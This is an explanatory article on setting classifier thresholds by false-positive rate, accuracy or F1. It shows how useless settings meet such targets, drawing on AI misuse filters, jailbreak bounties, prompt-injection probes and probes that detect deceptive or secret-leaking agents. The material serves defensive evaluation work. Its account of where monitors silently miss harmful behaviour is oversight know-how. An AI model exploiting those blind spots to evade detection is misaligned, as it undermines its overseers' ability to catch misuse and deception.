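# Choosing a classifier threshold by a single metric, and the useless settings that satisfy it

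## What is a classifier threshold, and why is it so often set by the false-positive rate?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Companies that offer chatbots use misuse classifiers to sort user requests and model replies into two categories, harmful and benign. A misuse classifier gives each item a score, which is higher the more likely the item is to be harmful, and someone at the company picks the threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. A flag may mean that the system refuses the request, cuts off the reply, or passes the conversation to a slower and costlier check. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of them rescores a reply with every new token (a word or piece of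 a word), and the system stops the reply once a score passes the threshold.

Training determines a classifier's scores, and the threshold is chosen afterwards. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind train a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. They adjust the probe until its scores match the labels on example prompts as closely as possible. This training doesn't use the threshold, τ, which they choose later on separate validation prompts. The same trained probe can therefore give different filters, depending on τ.

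In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used two different thresholds for the same classifier, which took little compute to run. In their first experiment with it, flagged traffic only went to a second, more accurate classifier, so a false alarm did little harm. They therefore set the threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Later, to compare the same classifier with others on equal terms, they reset its threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

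Keeping the default threshold is also a choice. Many classifiers output a number between 0 and 1 and use 0.5 as the default. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested probes that look for instructions an attacker has planted in an email or web page for an AI agent to follow. At 0.5, the probe with standard training sent a median of 315,000 out of every million tool outputs to a second check, assuming 10,000 of the million carried an attack. At least 305,000 of those checks were on harmless text. At one second each, the 315,000 checks would take about 88 hours.

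The default threshold in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which nobody had validated on any data, performs much better on ordinary instructions than on hard negatives, which are benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. At that threshold, four probes flagged 59% to 81% of harmful prompts, 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, and 29% to 42% of hard negatives.

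### The basic rates and the ROC curve

Suppose a threshold is in place and 1,000 requests come in, 100 of them harmful. (The figures are invented.) Every request falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The standard rates are all ratios of numbers in this table.

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the classifier flags: 18 of 900, or 2%.
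- The detection rate, also known as the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful items that it flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The miss rate, or false-negative rate (FNR), is the share of harmful items that it lets through: 20 of 100. It always equals one minus the detection rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 80 of 98, about 82%.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

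An FPR of 2% means that 2% of benign examples are flagged, not that 2% of flags are wrong. Here 18 of the 98 flags are wrong, about 18%. The FPR uses only the benign row, so someone with no harmful examples can still measure it. The detection rate uses only the harmful row. Precision uses both rows, so it changes whenever the base rate changes, even if the classifier and its threshold stay the same.

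All of these numbers are for one threshold, but the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name from wartime radar) covers every threshold. It plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. When the threshold is above every score, the classifier flags nothing, so both rates are zero and the curve starts in the lower left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve steps up by 1/100 each time the threshold passes the score of one of the 100 harmful items, and right by 1/900 each time it passes the score of one of the 900 benign items. When the threshold is below every score, the classifier flags everything and the curve ends in the upper right corner. Scores that carry no information give roughly a diagonal line. A good classifier's curve climbs steeply at the left edge, because the harmful items are at the top of the ranking.

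Moving the threshold picks a different point on the same curve, whereas retraining the classifier changes the curve itself. Near the left edge, where false positives are rare, a small move can greatly change the detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports two points for a probe used to detect falsification by AI agents. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns in the conversation, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. With one that flagged 1%, it caught 18.9%, a third as many.

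### The usual recipe

In practice, many developers choose the point by fixing the FPR in advance. The procedure is short:

1. Collect benign items that resemble the expected traffic. They must be held-out data, meaning examples that the developers kept out of training.
2. Run the finished classifier over them and record the scores.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Decide what share of benign items the system may flag.
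5. Place the threshold so that this share of the scores lies above it.

With 1,000 benign items and a target FPR of 1%, ten items may score above the threshold. If the tenth highest score is 0.83 and the eleventh is 0.79, a threshold of 0.79 leaves exactly ten items above it, for a measured FPR of 10 in 1,000. Any value from 0.79 up to just under 0.83 would flag the same ten. This threshold is the 99th percentile, or 0.99 quantile, of the benign scores. Only ties can prevent an exact match. If the tenth, eleventh and twelfth items all score 0.83, no threshold flags exactly ten, and the developer has to choose between flagging nine and flagging twelve.

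Published detectors differ mainly in what they count as benign and in the share of benign inputs they allow to be flagged. Kale and Vishwanath use this method as their alternative to the 0.5 default. They set the threshold to flag 1% of an application's normal tool outputs, and note that this "needs no attack examples". Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, trained a probe to warn that an AI agent is about to leak a secret under pressure from another agent. He allowed a 5% false-positive rate, measured on control runs in which the other agent never asks for the secret. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison uses the same method with a much stricter target, 0.1% of WildChat.

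On new data, the false-positive rate will be close to the target but seldom equal to it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) aimed for 5% using 50 harmless prompts and measured 5.2% to 7.6% on 50 others.

### Why the target is popular

Thresholds are often set by the false-positive rate partly because benign text is easier to get than attacks. A company with a working chatbot has as much benign text as it wants. To see how often their later classifiers refused ordinary users, Sharma and colleagues drew 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. To collect attacks on their first system, they invited 405 people to a bounty programme, paid out $95,000, and received 113 reports of attempted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). Those reports came from people seeking a bounty, who are a different population from people who want a weapon. Kramár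 and colleagues' cyberattack data had a similar split. Much of the benign material came from user traffic with the personal details removed, while security experts picked and labelled the short attack prompts and a generator wrote the multi-turn ones.

People also disagree about which examples are harmful. Kramár and colleagues label a student's question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked as benign, along with a programmer's request to review code for vulnerabilities, but an attacker might type much the same words. Sharma and colleagues found that their automated grading struggled to tell harmless background knowledge from information that would actually help someone build a weapon. The detection rate depends on how such cases are labeled, whereas few people would dispute that a request for a pasta recipe is benign.

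False positives are also easier to notice than false negatives. A user who gets a refusal knows it at once and may complain or leave, while a harmful request that slips through usually draws no complaint. Sharma and colleagues wanted low false-positive rates "to avoid frustrating legitimate users". Their first system, whose design and thresholds prioritized robustness, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which they call impractical. A later system added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but resetting the thresholds was only one of the changes. The later classifiers also had new training data and covered a narrower subject, chemical weapons.

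The FPR is also convenient because live traffic can provide a rough upper limit on it without labels. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system over a month of production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. If harm is rare, nearly all the traffic is benign, so the true FPR cannot be much above this flag rate. The flag rate does not put a similar limit on the miss rate.

The best argument for watching false positives, though, is that they can far outnumber true positives when harmful requests are rare, even at a low FPR. Suppose a classifier has a 90% detection rate and a 1% FPR, and 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign requests, which is 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of 0.9%. A reviewer who works through the queue opens about 111 benign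 conversations for every harmful one.

Nothing is wrong with the classifier here except the rarity of what it looks for. The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, is

precision = (*b* × TPR) / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

and the same classifier, with the same threshold, gives very different queues as *b* changes:

| Harmful share of traffic | True flags per million | False flags per million | Precision |
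|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In the third row, a perfect detection rate would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the FPR to a tenth would raise it to 47.4%, a figure that *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates for defences against impersonation and fraud. Detection can only rise from 90% to 100%, while the FPR can fall by a factor of ten and then by ten again, so an engineer with an overflowing review queue tries to reduce false positives. How low the FPR needs to be depends on the consequences of a flag. The same paper notes that a callback before a large money transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls can.

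In Raghav's experiment, 38 of the 1,825 calls to the model in the test set were leaks, about 1 in 48. His probe caught 82% of them, or 31. If it also flagged 5% of the other 1,787 calls, the rate he had set on the control runs, that would add about 89 false flags, and only about 26% of all its flags would point at a real leak. This low precision doesn't show up in test sets with equal numbers of harmful and benign items. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, therefore recalculates precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10% to better reflect how many wrong flags a moderator will see.

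Computer security ran into the problem much earlier. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied the base-rate fallacy, the habit of judging a test by its error rates while forgetting how rare the condition is, to the detection of break-ins. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his paper and finds that the field still has no clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate is. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than expected, and attributes the excess to the base rate. It argues, unusually, that having human analysts sift the extra alerts is better than lowering the FPR further, which would risk missing real attacks.

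Axelsson required both a low false-alarm rate and a high detection rate. The Neyman–Pearson formulation in statistics also considers both, since it seeks the highest detection rate that a cap on false positives allows. The recipe above uses only the cap. Kale and Vishwanath, Raghav, and Cunningham and colleagues all measured how much their detectors caught, but they did so separately, after setting the threshold. In the worked example, the 1,000 items used to set the threshold at 0.79 were all benign.

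## Why can a useless classifier meet a false-positive target?

A target such as "an FPR of at most 1%" limits how far to the right a classifier's point may lie on the ROC plot, but it doesn't limit the point's height, which is the share of harmful items the classifier catches. A classifier can therefore meet the target whether it catches every harmful item or none.

This follows from the recipe, which takes the threshold from benign scores alone. Two classifiers that score benign items alike get the same threshold, however differently they score harmful ones. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, prove a guarantee for the recipe that makes the gap plain. They build detectors that learn only from safe examples. Given *m* fresh safe examples and a target *q*, they put the threshold at the 1 − *q* quantile of the scores. With probability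 at least 1 − δ, the true FPR is then no higher than

*q* + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*m*)

With 100,000 safe examples and δ = 5%, the extra term is about 0.43 percentage points. The proof requires no harmful items and does not assume that the score is related to harm, so it would work equally well for scores from a random number generator. Chen and colleagues point out that controlling false positives does not by itself bound the miss rate.

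### Useless settings that pass

A configuration is everything developers fix before use: the model, its training run, the way they combine scores, and the thresholds. A degenerate solution is a configuration that meets the stated target but does not do the classifier's job. Several quite different degenerate solutions can meet a false-positive target.

A filter that never flags anything has a false-positive rate (FPR) of zero, so it meets any false-positive target. This can happen by accident. Suppose a bug makes a classifier return 0.2 for every input, and the threshold is set at the 99th percentile of its benign scores. The threshold is then 0.2, no item scores above it, and the validation run shows an FPR of 0%.

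An alarm can avoid false positives and still miss the events it is meant to detect. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tests alarms for industrial plants against simulated tampering with sensor readings and commands. The simplest is a limit alarm, which goes off when a reading leaves its permitted range. It gives no false positives while the plant runs inside that range. But at two of the paper's four severity levels, the tampered readings also stay inside the range, so the alarm does not go off.

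Flagging at random also meets the target. A filter that flags a random 1% of all items has an FPR of 1% and, on average, a detection rate of 1%. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, it flags about nine benign requests and one harmful one. In general, flagging a random share α of items gives the point (α, α), on the diagonal of the ROC plot and just inside the strip.

A good classifier whose scores have been reversed can still meet a 1% false-positive target, even though it performs worse than flagging items at random. The reversal can happen if someone swaps the two labels in the training data, or if a program reads a model's "probability of benign" as its harm score. The most innocent-looking items then get the highest scores. A threshold set to flag exactly 1% of the benign items still does so, but it flags the least suspicious ones and hardly any harmful items.

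Detectors can also do worse than chance without such a mistake. Chen and colleagues tried Deep SVDD, which trains a neural network to map safe examples close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as the score. On one language model, Ministral 8B, it caught 2.2% of unsafe examples at an FPR of 5%, less than half the 5% that random flagging would be expected to catch. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 96.4% at the same FPR.

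A score may also track something irrelevant. The recipe can be applied even to word count. If harmful and benign requests have the same distribution of lengths, a threshold that flags the longest 1% of benign requests will flag only 1% of harmful ones. A learned score can also be irrelevant, in ways that are harder to spot. One of Chen and colleagues' own detectors scores a text by its distance from groups of safe training texts, so it measures unfamiliarity. When they added two kinds of harmless text that the training data lacked, a random unsafe text scored below a random harmless one more often than not on three of the six language models they tried.

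A score can sort nearly all traffic correctly and still fail because of a few hard negatives. Suppose 2% of benign requests come from toxicology students, and these all score higher than every attack, while the remaining benign requests all score lower. With a 1% false-positive target, the threshold has to be above every attack's score, so the filter catches no attacks. With a target slightly above 2%, it catches them all. In *ROC Analysis*, Flach (2016) describes an extreme version in which half of one class gets the highest scores and the other half gets the lowest. He notes that nothing about such a classifier is random, even though its average ranking is no better than chance.

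### Minimising false positives and capping them

Minimizing the false-positive rate (FPR) is different from keeping it under 1%, because flagging nothing always achieves the minimum. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of a classifier, leaves the threshold at 0.5 for all of them, and ships the version with the lowest FPR. This rule favors versions that give low scores to all items, including the ones they should flag. If one version scores every item below 0.5, the team will ship it because its FPR is zero.

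A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.9% and a detection rate of 80% meets a 1% cap, and so does a filter that flags nothing. The cap gives no reason to prefer either, so the choice depends on something else. In the Neyman–Pearson formulation that is the detection rate, but when nobody measures it, the choice may depend on price, speed or a setting nobody changed.

### The same target with four different classifiers

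A simple model shows how much room the strip leaves. In this model, benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow one with mean *d* and the same standard deviation. At *d* = 0 the score carries no information, and at *d* = 3 the two distributions barely overlap.

For an FPR of 1%, the threshold has to leave 1% of the benign curve above it, which puts it at 2.326. This calculation doesn't involve *d*. The detection rate does:

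detection rate = 1 − Φ(2.326 − *d*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The last column of the table below applies each classifier to a million requests, 100 of them harmful.

| *d* | Threshold | FPR | Detection rate | Flags per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.326 | 1% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2.326 | 1% | 9% | 10,008 |
| 2 | 2.326 | 1% | 37% | 10,036 |
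| 3 | 2.326 | 1% | 75% | 10,074 |

All four classifiers meet the target exactly, and an engineer who looks only at the number of flags can't tell them apart. The best classifier produces 74 more flags per million requests than the useless one, but chance alone changes the number of false flags by about 100 from one million requests to the next.

A reversed score has a negative *d*. With the FPR still at 1%, the detection rate is 0.04% at *d* = −1 and about 5 in 100 million at *d* = −3.

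Real scores seldom follow such neat curves or have two curves of the same width. The model also obscures the fact that *d* depends as much on the harmful items as on the classifier. For example, Blakely draws the mildest tampering from a distribution fitted to each sensor's normal variation, so any detector would find it hard to distinguish from normal operation. A classifier might have *d* = 3 for the attacks its developers collected and *d* = 1 for those that arrive a year later. Its detection rate would then drop from 75% to 9% with no change in the FPR.

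### What moving the threshold can repair

With a fixed score at *d* = 3 and a 1% cap on the FPR, a threshold of 2.326 catches 75% of harmful items. A stricter threshold of 3.09 lowers the FPR to 0.1% but catches only 46%. Lowering a threshold never reduces detection, so the best choice is the lowest threshold the cap allows. The usual recipe finds that threshold by taking the 99th percentile, and no other single threshold does better for the same score and cap. If the result is still useless, the problem is the score or the cap.

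Moving the threshold so that the FPR exceeds the cap catches more harmful items, but how far the FPR must rise depends on *d*. To catch 75% of harmful items, a classifier with *d* = 3 needs an FPR of 1%, compared with 9% for *d* = 2, 37% for *d* = 1 and 75% for *d* = 0. In the toxicology students example, by contrast, a small increase in the cap fixes the problem completely. Someone who has measured only the FPR can't tell which of these situations they are in.

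Developers often convert raw scores into probabilities, but this doesn't help if the items stay in the same order, because the ROC curve doesn't change. Flach points out that logistic calibration, a common method, keeps the order the same.

The simplest such change is to reverse the order. This turns the classifier with *d* = −3 into one with *d* = 3, and its detection rate at a 1% FPR goes from practically zero to 75%. Another change is to flag only a middle band of scores, which helps when harmful items cluster there with benign items both above and below, because no single threshold can pick out the band. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the general rule, which is to flag the scores where the density of harmful items divided by the density of benign items is highest. In the normal model this ratio is e^(*ds* − *d*²/2) for a score *s*. It rises with the score when *d* is positive and falls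 when *d* is negative, so the rule flags high scores in the first case and low scores in the second. Calculating the ratio requires harmful examples, which the recipe was supposed to make unnecessary.

A few examples may be enough to correct a detector's scores. Chen and colleagues built a detector of unfamiliar text and adjusted its scores separately within each group of similar texts, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. Before the adjustment, a random unsafe text scored higher than a random harmless one 27% to 75% of the time, depending on the language model. Afterwards, it did so at least 96% of the time on all six models.

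Sometimes the score has already lost the information that separates safe from unsafe inputs. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which one feature separates the two perfectly, while many other features turn on and off in the same way for both. A score that uses only the informative feature catches every unsafe input, but if the score adds up all the features, its ranking approaches chance as the number of noisy features grows. Either score can be given a threshold that meets the FPR target. No threshold on the summed score can recover the lost information, so the developers would have to go back to the features.

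### Several thresholds, one target

With a single score, normally only one threshold gives an FPR of exactly 1%, but most large filters have more than one threshold. Thompson (2003), in *Assessing the diagnostic accuracy of a sequence of tests*, studied this in medicine, where a patient may take a screening test every year and counts as positive if any result is positive. With two tests, each with its own threshold, the ROC curve becomes a surface, and infinitely many pairs of thresholds give the same overall FPR.

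A count of the unknowns shows why. Let a system have *k* thresholds, *t*₁ to *t*ₖ. The requirement that the whole system flag a share α of benign items is one equation:

FPR(*t*₁, …, *t*ₖ) = α

If a classifier has one threshold, generally only one setting gives a false-positive rate (FPR) of exactly α. With two thresholds, someone can choose *t*₁ within a certain range and then solve for *t*₂, so the solutions form a curve. In general, the solutions for *k* thresholds form a set of *k* − 1 dimensions. For example, a filter with separate detectors for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with its own threshold, has a three-dimensional set of solutions. This count assumes that the FPR changes smoothly and that every threshold affects it. On a finite sample, the FPR changes in steps, so each solution becomes a small patch of equivalent settings. If the FPR only has to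 be at most α, the set of solutions has all *k* dimensions.

How much detection varies along such a curve depends on how unequal the detectors are. For example, a system might combine two detectors from the normal model, a good one with *d* = 3 and a poor one with *d* = 1, and flag an item if either fires. We assume that their scores are independent among benign items and among harmful ones. If the good detector flags a share *a* of benign items and the poor one a share *b*, a benign item passes both with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). For a total FPR of 1%, this product must equal 0.99. Likewise, the probability that both detectors miss a harmful item is the product of their individual miss rates.

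With an equal split of the allowed false positives, each detector may flag 0.501% of benign items, which puts both thresholds at 2.575. The good detector then catches 66.5% of harmful items and the poor one catches 5.8%. Together they miss 32% of harmful items (0.335 × 0.942) and catch 68%. Other splits give the following results.

| Benign items the good detector flags | Benign items the poor detector flags | Total FPR | Detection rate |
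|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1% | 75% |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 1% | 51% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Here, splitting the allowance equally is worse than switching the poor detector off. The best split gives the poor detector less than a thousandth of the allowance, and detection still rounds to 75%. But a single threshold on a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights of 3 and 1, catches 80% at the same FPR. The target therefore also doesn't determine how to combine the detectors.

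Thompson's own example is less lopsided and perhaps more typical. A patient takes the same test twice, and the disease raises the second result more than the first. She fixes the overall FPR at 10%. If the first test flags 9% of healthy people and the second flags 1%, together they detect 30% of the sick. With equal thresholds, each test flags 5.7% of healthy people and together they detect 35% of the sick. With the best thresholds, found by grid search, the first test flags 0.4% of healthy people and the second flags 9.7%, and together they detect 39% of the sick. She notes that equal thresholds are nevertheless the usual practice in repeated screening.

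*ReAP* (2026) also sets thresholds by false-alarm rate. Its monitor has one detector that recognises failures and another that predicts them, and an alarm sounds if either fires. *ReAP* sets both detectors to the same nominal false-alarm rate α. This guarantees only that the combined rate stays below 2α, so *ReAP* then measures the combined rate on held-out data. If each detector had a 1% false-alarm rate, the combined rate would be 1.99% if they were independent and 1% if they always fired together. Neither figure depends on how many failures the detectors catch.

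### Cascades

In a cascade, classifiers run in sequence, and each passes on only the items it flags. The system flags an item only if every stage does, so a stricter first stage can only lower the FPR. It also saves compute, since fewer items reach the more compute-intensive second stage. The detection rate falls as well, but measuring that drop requires harmful examples.

Suppose the poor detector (*d* = 1) comes first and the good one (*d* = 3) second, again with independent scores. The first stage forwards 50% of benign items, and the second flags 2% of the benign items it receives. The total FPR is 1%, and the cascade catches 70% of harmful items. An engineer then tightens the first stage so that it forwards only 10% of benign items. The FPR drops to 0.2%, and if nearly all traffic is benign, the second stage processes about four fifths fewer items. But the detection rate, which the engineer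 may not be measuring, drops to 32%.

The engineer can use the spare allowance by loosening the second stage until the total FPR is 1% again, but detection rises only to 37%, because the second stage can't flag an item that never reaches it. In the extreme case, the first stage forwards 1% of benign items and the second stage flags everything it receives. The total FPR is still exactly 1% and the cascade costs even less to run, but detection falls to 9%.

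Measurements on web traffic show a similar spread. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tests cascades that decide which web requests deserve a closer look. In each cascade, a first stage that takes little compute forwards the top 20% of traffic to Jev, a model that takes more. The developers set Jev's threshold so that each cascade as a whole escalates 5% of benign calibration traffic. They kept path traversal, an attack that tries to reach files outside the permitted folder, out of training. Jev alone escalated 99% of path traversal requests, while the cascade escalated 79% with a small language model as its first stage and 19% with a model that counts short sequences of text.

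A third first stage used hand-written rules and no attack data. Its cascade escalated 97% of the traversal requests but only 29% of the authentication-bypass attacks. The rules gave 80% of the bypass attacks a score of zero, as they did for most benign traffic. A first stage may therefore escalate nearly all attacks of one kind and miss most of another, with the same overall FPR.

Viola and Jones's *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* describes a face detector in which each stage is trained for a high detection rate and only a modest FPR. Ten independent stages that each catch 99% of faces and let through 30% of other images would together catch 90% of faces, with an FPR of about 0.0006%. If the only requirement were an FPR of 30% per stage, ten stages that each accepted 30% of images at random would meet it. Together they would have the same final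 FPR, but they would catch only about 0.0006% of faces.

### How cost, speed and defaults pick the setting

When many settings meet a target, choosing among them requires another criterion. Cost is a natural one because an operator can measure it without labels. At the prices in *Escalate or Close*, running Jev on every request would cost about $93,000 a year if ten million requests came in daily. Running it on only 20% of them would cost roughly $19,000, plus the cost of the first stage. The savings would be the same whether detection fell from 99% to 97% or from 99% to 19%.

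*CascadeFilter* (2026) explicitly minimizes cost, subject to a target accuracy. Its cascade sorts documents in three stages: a small model reads extracts, the same model reads the full text, and a costly model decides the remaining cases. Each of the first two stages has a threshold, and the program looks for the pair with the lowest expected cost that still reaches the target. The expected cost is the cost of running the first stage on every document, plus the second on those the first doesn't settle, plus the third on those that neither settles. Measuring the accuracy, unlike the cost, requires the costly model's answers as labels.

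If the same search had a cap on false positives instead of an accuracy target, it could select a filter that never flags anything. The search favors threshold pairs that settle every document at the first stage, because the second stage then doesn't run. A pair that settles them all as "benign" has a false-positive rate of zero, so it meets the cap.

Smaller savings in compute can also raise the miss rate. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a chain of filters in which a lightweight classifier decides clear cases and forwards those that score within a set margin of 0.5. Narrowing the margin saves compute but raises the miss rate. For several kinds of content, the margin mostly changed the speed, because few items scored near the threshold. The margin matters more when the threshold is not 0.5. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 forwards scores from 0.10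 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 forwards scores from 0 to 0.30, and processing those items takes up most of the running time. An engineer trying to speed up such a system would shrink the margin first. Kramár and colleagues likewise control the extra compute their cascade uses through the share of items whose probe score lies between two thresholds.

The temptation to forward less traffic depends on how much money it would save. In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first stage costs about a third as much per item as the second, but it accounts for about 77% of the total cost because so little traffic reaches the second stage. Halving the share forwarded would save only about 12% of the total. Their second-stage classifier, used on its own, flags 0.1% of WildChat. Since the cascade can't flag more than its second stage would, the first-stage threshold could be set based on the detection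 rate.

Defaults can also produce a useless setting without anyone intending it. A library may start every threshold at 0.5, or a developer may copy one value of α into both halves of a monitor because the configuration file has a single field for it. The order in which a program searches thresholds can also be a default. Many teams try thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first combination that meets the cap on false positives. If the list starts with the strictest thresholds, the search stops at the setting that flags least, which often flags nothing. If the list starts with the loosest, the same program with the same cap and data stops at a setting that uses nearly the whole allowance. With a single working score, this looser setting is close to the best available. With two or more thresholds, it may lie anywhere along the curve of solutions, because the order of the list determines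 which threshold tightens first.

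## Do accuracy, F1 and other single metrics avoid the problem?

A false-positive cap ignores harmful items, so a developer might replace it with a metric that counts them. A developer can test such a metric by checking how high a classifier can score on it without looking at the items. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) does this for about twenty metrics. It uses a classifier that flags a share of the items at random, and calculates which share gives the best expected score on each metric. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues, 2023) later proved that no other classifier that ignores its input does better on average, as long as the test items are in random order and the metric doesn't depend on that order.

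The table applies their results to traffic in which 1 item in 100 is harmful. F1 combines precision with the detection rate, and Youden's index is the detection rate minus the FPR.

| Metric | Best share to flag at random | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | nothing | 99% |
| Detection rate | everything | 100% |
| Precision | any share above zero | 1% |
| F1 | everything | 0.02 |
| Youden's index | any share | 0 |

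### Accuracy, detection rate and precision

Accuracy is the share of all items that a classifier puts in the right category. A filter that never flags anything misclassifies only the harmful items, so its accuracy is one minus the base rate. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, this filter makes 100 errors per million requests, and its accuracy is 99.99%. A classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate makes 10,009 errors per million, made up of 10 misses and 9,999 false alarms. Its accuracy is about 99.0%, so a team choosing by accuracy would pick the filter that never flags anything.

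Compared with never flagging anything, a filter removes one error with each correct flag and adds one with each false flag. It is therefore more accurate only if more than half of its flags are correct. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a detection rate of 90%, its false positive rate would have to be below 0.009%. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues ran at Anthropic flagged 0.05% of production queries. If 1 in 10,000 of those queries were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct, and the system would be less accurate than one that never flagged anything.

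The detection rate alone has the opposite flaw to the FPR alone, because a filter that flags everything catches every harmful item.

Precision does better against random flagging. A random flagger's expected precision equals the base rate however much it flags, which is a terrible score when harm is rare. But precision can be perfect for a classifier that hardly ever flags anything. If it flags only the one item it scores highest, and that item is harmful, its precision is 100% even if it misses 99 others. (If it flags nothing, precision is zero divided by zero and has no value.)

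A high precision target can make even a good classifier miss almost all harmful items. The best classifier in the previous section's normal model has *d* = 3. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a threshold of 2.326, it catches 75% of harmful items, but only 0.7% of its flags are correct. Raising the threshold to 5 increases precision to 89%, but the classifier then catches only 2.3% of harmful items.

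### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

F1 is twice the number of true flags divided by the sum of the number of flags and the number of harmful items. In the first section's table, with 80 true flags, 98 flags and 100 harmful items, F1 is 160/198, or 0.81. The formula doesn't count benign items that the filter correctly leaves alone, so a filter that flags nothing gets no credit for them. Its F1 is zero because it has no true flags.

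Now suppose a classifier flags a random share *p* of *n* items, of which a share *b* are harmful. It makes *pn* flags, there are *bn* harmful items, and on average *pbn* of the flags are true. So

F1 ≈ 2*pbn* / (*pn* + *bn*) = 2*bp* / (*b* + *p*)

Dividing top and bottom by *p* gives 2*b*/(1 + *b*/*p*), which rises as *p* rises. A random flagger therefore gets its highest F1, 2*b*/(1 + *b*), at *p* = 1, when it flags everything. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if a classifier gives every item the same score, flagging everything maximizes expected F1 at any base rate above zero.

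How much this matters depends on the base rate of the test set. When 1 in 10,000 items is harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.0002. When half are harmful, it gives 0.67. The classifier with 90% detection and a 1% FPR scores 0.018 on the first test set and 0.94 on the second, so an F1 value means little without the score for flagging everything on the same data. Some trained classifiers score lower than flagging everything. Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard algorithms to recognise heart disease in a dataset of 303 patients, 46% of whom had it. Two of the five, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, got a lower F-score than labelling every patient as ill. The test set had only about 30 patients, so chance may explain part of the shortfall.

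Lipton and colleagues also show that if a classifier's scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Calibrated means that 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. Flagging one more item with score *s* adds, on average, 2*s* to the top of the F1 fraction and 1 to the bottom, which raises F1 only if 2*s* is greater than the current F1. A worse classifier therefore gets a lower threshold. One that can reach an F1 of 0.9 gets a threshold of 0.45, while one that can only reach 0.001 gets a threshold of 0.0005 and flags nearly everything.

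For a single classifier, the low F1 would reveal this, but many systems average F1 over several categories. Lipton and colleagues studied a program that chooses from 26,853 subject terms for biomedical articles, based on their titles and abstracts. It used linear regression on word counts, after a compression step that can lose the signal of very rare words. They set the thresholds to maximize macro-F1, the unweighted average of F1 across the terms. The program assigned several very rare terms to more than a third of the test articles. It assigned "Platypus" 980 times, almost as often as "Adult" (1,063 times). The best F1 it could reach for "Platypus" was about 0.0005, so the threshold for that term was about 0.0002, compared with 0.46 for "Humans", where it could reach an F1 of 0.92.

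A misuse filter with separate detectors for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons could go wrong in the same way. Suppose three detectors work well, the fourth produces random scores, and 1% of the test items belong to the fourth category. If the fourth detector flags nothing, its F1 is zero. If it flags everything, its F1 is about 0.02, which raises macro-F1, the average over the four detectors, by 0.005. Choosing thresholds to maximize macro-F1 would therefore make the filter block every request.

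Micro-F1, the usual alternative, adds up the counts for all categories before calculating a single F1. Lipton and colleagues show that for a rare category with an uninformative detector, micro-F1 is highest when the detector never flags anything. The filter would then score well while catching nothing in that category.

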